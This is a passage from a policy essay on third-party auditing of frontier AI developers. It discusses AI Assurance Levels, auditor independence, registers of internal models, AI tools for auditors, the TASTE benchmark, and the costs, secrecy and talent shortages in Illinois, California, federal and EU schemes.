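The value of an audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that readers would use to see how much that was.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the developer's honesty | What the auditor examines | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
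| AAL-1 | That much of what the developer supplies is accurate | Mainly particular AI systems | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important, because the auditor can rule out significant deception | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

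Since January, METR has obtained employee-like access at Anthropic, which probably meets part of AAL-2. An Illinois audit would be harder to assign to a level because the auditor must look at controls across the company, as in an AAL-2 audit, but may have to work mostly from the company's own documents.

The levels deal with deception and missing information better than they deal with missing expertise. If auditors had examined the plan for the 787 battery at AAL-4, they would have established that Boeing was being honest, but they might still have accepted the nail test, as Boeing and the FAA did. Brundage and colleagues separately recommend that auditors have deep expertise and form consortia when no single organisation has enough. It would help if auditors also stated in their reports which questions they were qualified to judge.

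Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the developer pay to be explored urgently. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and contracts to include standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, which would restore the ban that California dropped.

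Their most ambitious proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors by level and speciality. An overseer that repeated a sample of audits could catch lenient ones even if developers still chose and paid their auditors. But it would need its own scarce specialists, and it might come to share the outlook of the auditors it supervised.

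Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI developers. These organisations could gain from a duty to hire auditors, although the proposed overseer would restrict them too.

### Systems that regulators have not heard of

Regulators can't ask about a model if they don't know it exists. In Illinois, developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, but a model that only the company's staff use doesn't count as deployed. The yearly filing in an earlier version of the Illinois legislation covers the company's offices, owners and contacts, but not its models. The FRONTIER Act's filing also leaves out models.

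Both texts cover internal models. In Illinois, a developer's framework must address risks from internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, and its licensed verifiers would also examine internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the internal use of a dangerous model, but the order would have to identify the model.

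All this depends heavily on what the developer chooses to assess and how much it puts in the summary. If a summary does not mention a model, officials can't tell whether the model is harmless, has not been assessed, or does not exist, so, as in Dye's work, they can't treat the omission as a bad sign.

A confidential register of every model above the legal computing threshold, released or not, would remove much of that doubt. Officials could then ask about any model for which they had received no assessment. Developers already have to track this computation to know whether the law applies to them, so a register would add little work. The regulator would need little expertise to run it, although someone would occasionally need to check it against the developer's computing records. The regulator would also have to guard the register closely, because it would be valuable to thieves and rival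 companies.

Whistleblowers could also reveal an undisclosed model. The earlier Illinois text protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing safety incidents, so an engineer on a secret training project might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### AI tools for auditors

An auditor with few specialists could use AI models to read documents, check code and suggest what to ask for. This might offer some defence against information capture, since the models can read far more documents than a small team can. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive for the developer to hand over.

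Judging the quality of safety work is harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If each pair counts once, the model was right about 55 times, and random guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in 25. Since this was the best of the models tested, it may have had little real skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

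Auditors therefore can't assume that the next model will supply the judgement they lack. But TASTE doesn't cover everything auditors do, and models may be much better at noticing that a report contradicts the test results behind it, which is tedious work with a clear answer. They are likely to help most with getting through the volume of evidence and least with interpreting it, which is where the expertise gap does the most damage.

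Many of the strongest models also come from the companies that auditors would be checking. If an auditor of Anthropic used Claude on Anthropic's servers, the company might be able to see the auditor's questions. Claude might also overlook the same problems as Anthropic's staff, especially if they had used it to write the documents under review. An audit of whether Claude is trustworthy would be circular if it relied on Claude's analysis.

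A rival developer's model would be safer, as would one that the auditor can download and run on its own computers. The auditor could also plant known errors in a sample of documents to see whether the tool finds them. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 require applicants to describe the technologies they plan to use, so officials could ask who made each one and how the auditor had tested it.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce talent

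The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the registry at $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small group of AI specialists might not be able to, so the fee could keep out people with the expertise the state wants.

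Cost is a weaker objection when developers raise it. METR assessed Anthropic with a small team, and the Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A thorough audit of a whole company would cost more than METR's assessment, but probably still a very small share of that revenue.

Developers have a better argument about secrecy, because a leak could help competitors or attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems. But precautions against leaks can widen the expertise gap. The Illinois Act lets a developer forbid note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. Under those rules, an auditor would struggle to get the kind of outside specialist advice the FAA needed about batteries.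 The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because its licensed verifiers could bring in specialist subcontractors who accept the same confidentiality duties.

Secrecy also limits who can check the auditor's work. Illinois authorities are entitled only to the redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials read a licensed verifier's full report and supporting materials, so a second qualified reader could look for mistakes.

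The shortage of talent is the hardest objection to answer. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a legislative hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. The Chamber represents businesses that might prefer to avoid audits, but others share its concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

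Brundage and colleagues propose starting at AAL-1, which some evaluators can already provide, and adding accredited auditors as the field grows. This seems reasonable as long as audit reports state their limits clearly. But Illinois's audits start in January 2028, when California's criteria for expert auditors are due, so the first auditors may have few recognised standards to follow.

The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one until a year after the department licenses one that has room for a client. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' capacity and their independence from the industry. The EU code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, but the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both allowances are sensible, since an incompetent audit could be worse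 than none. But developers compete with verifiers for the same specialists and can usually pay more, so their hiring could prolong the shortage that excuses them.
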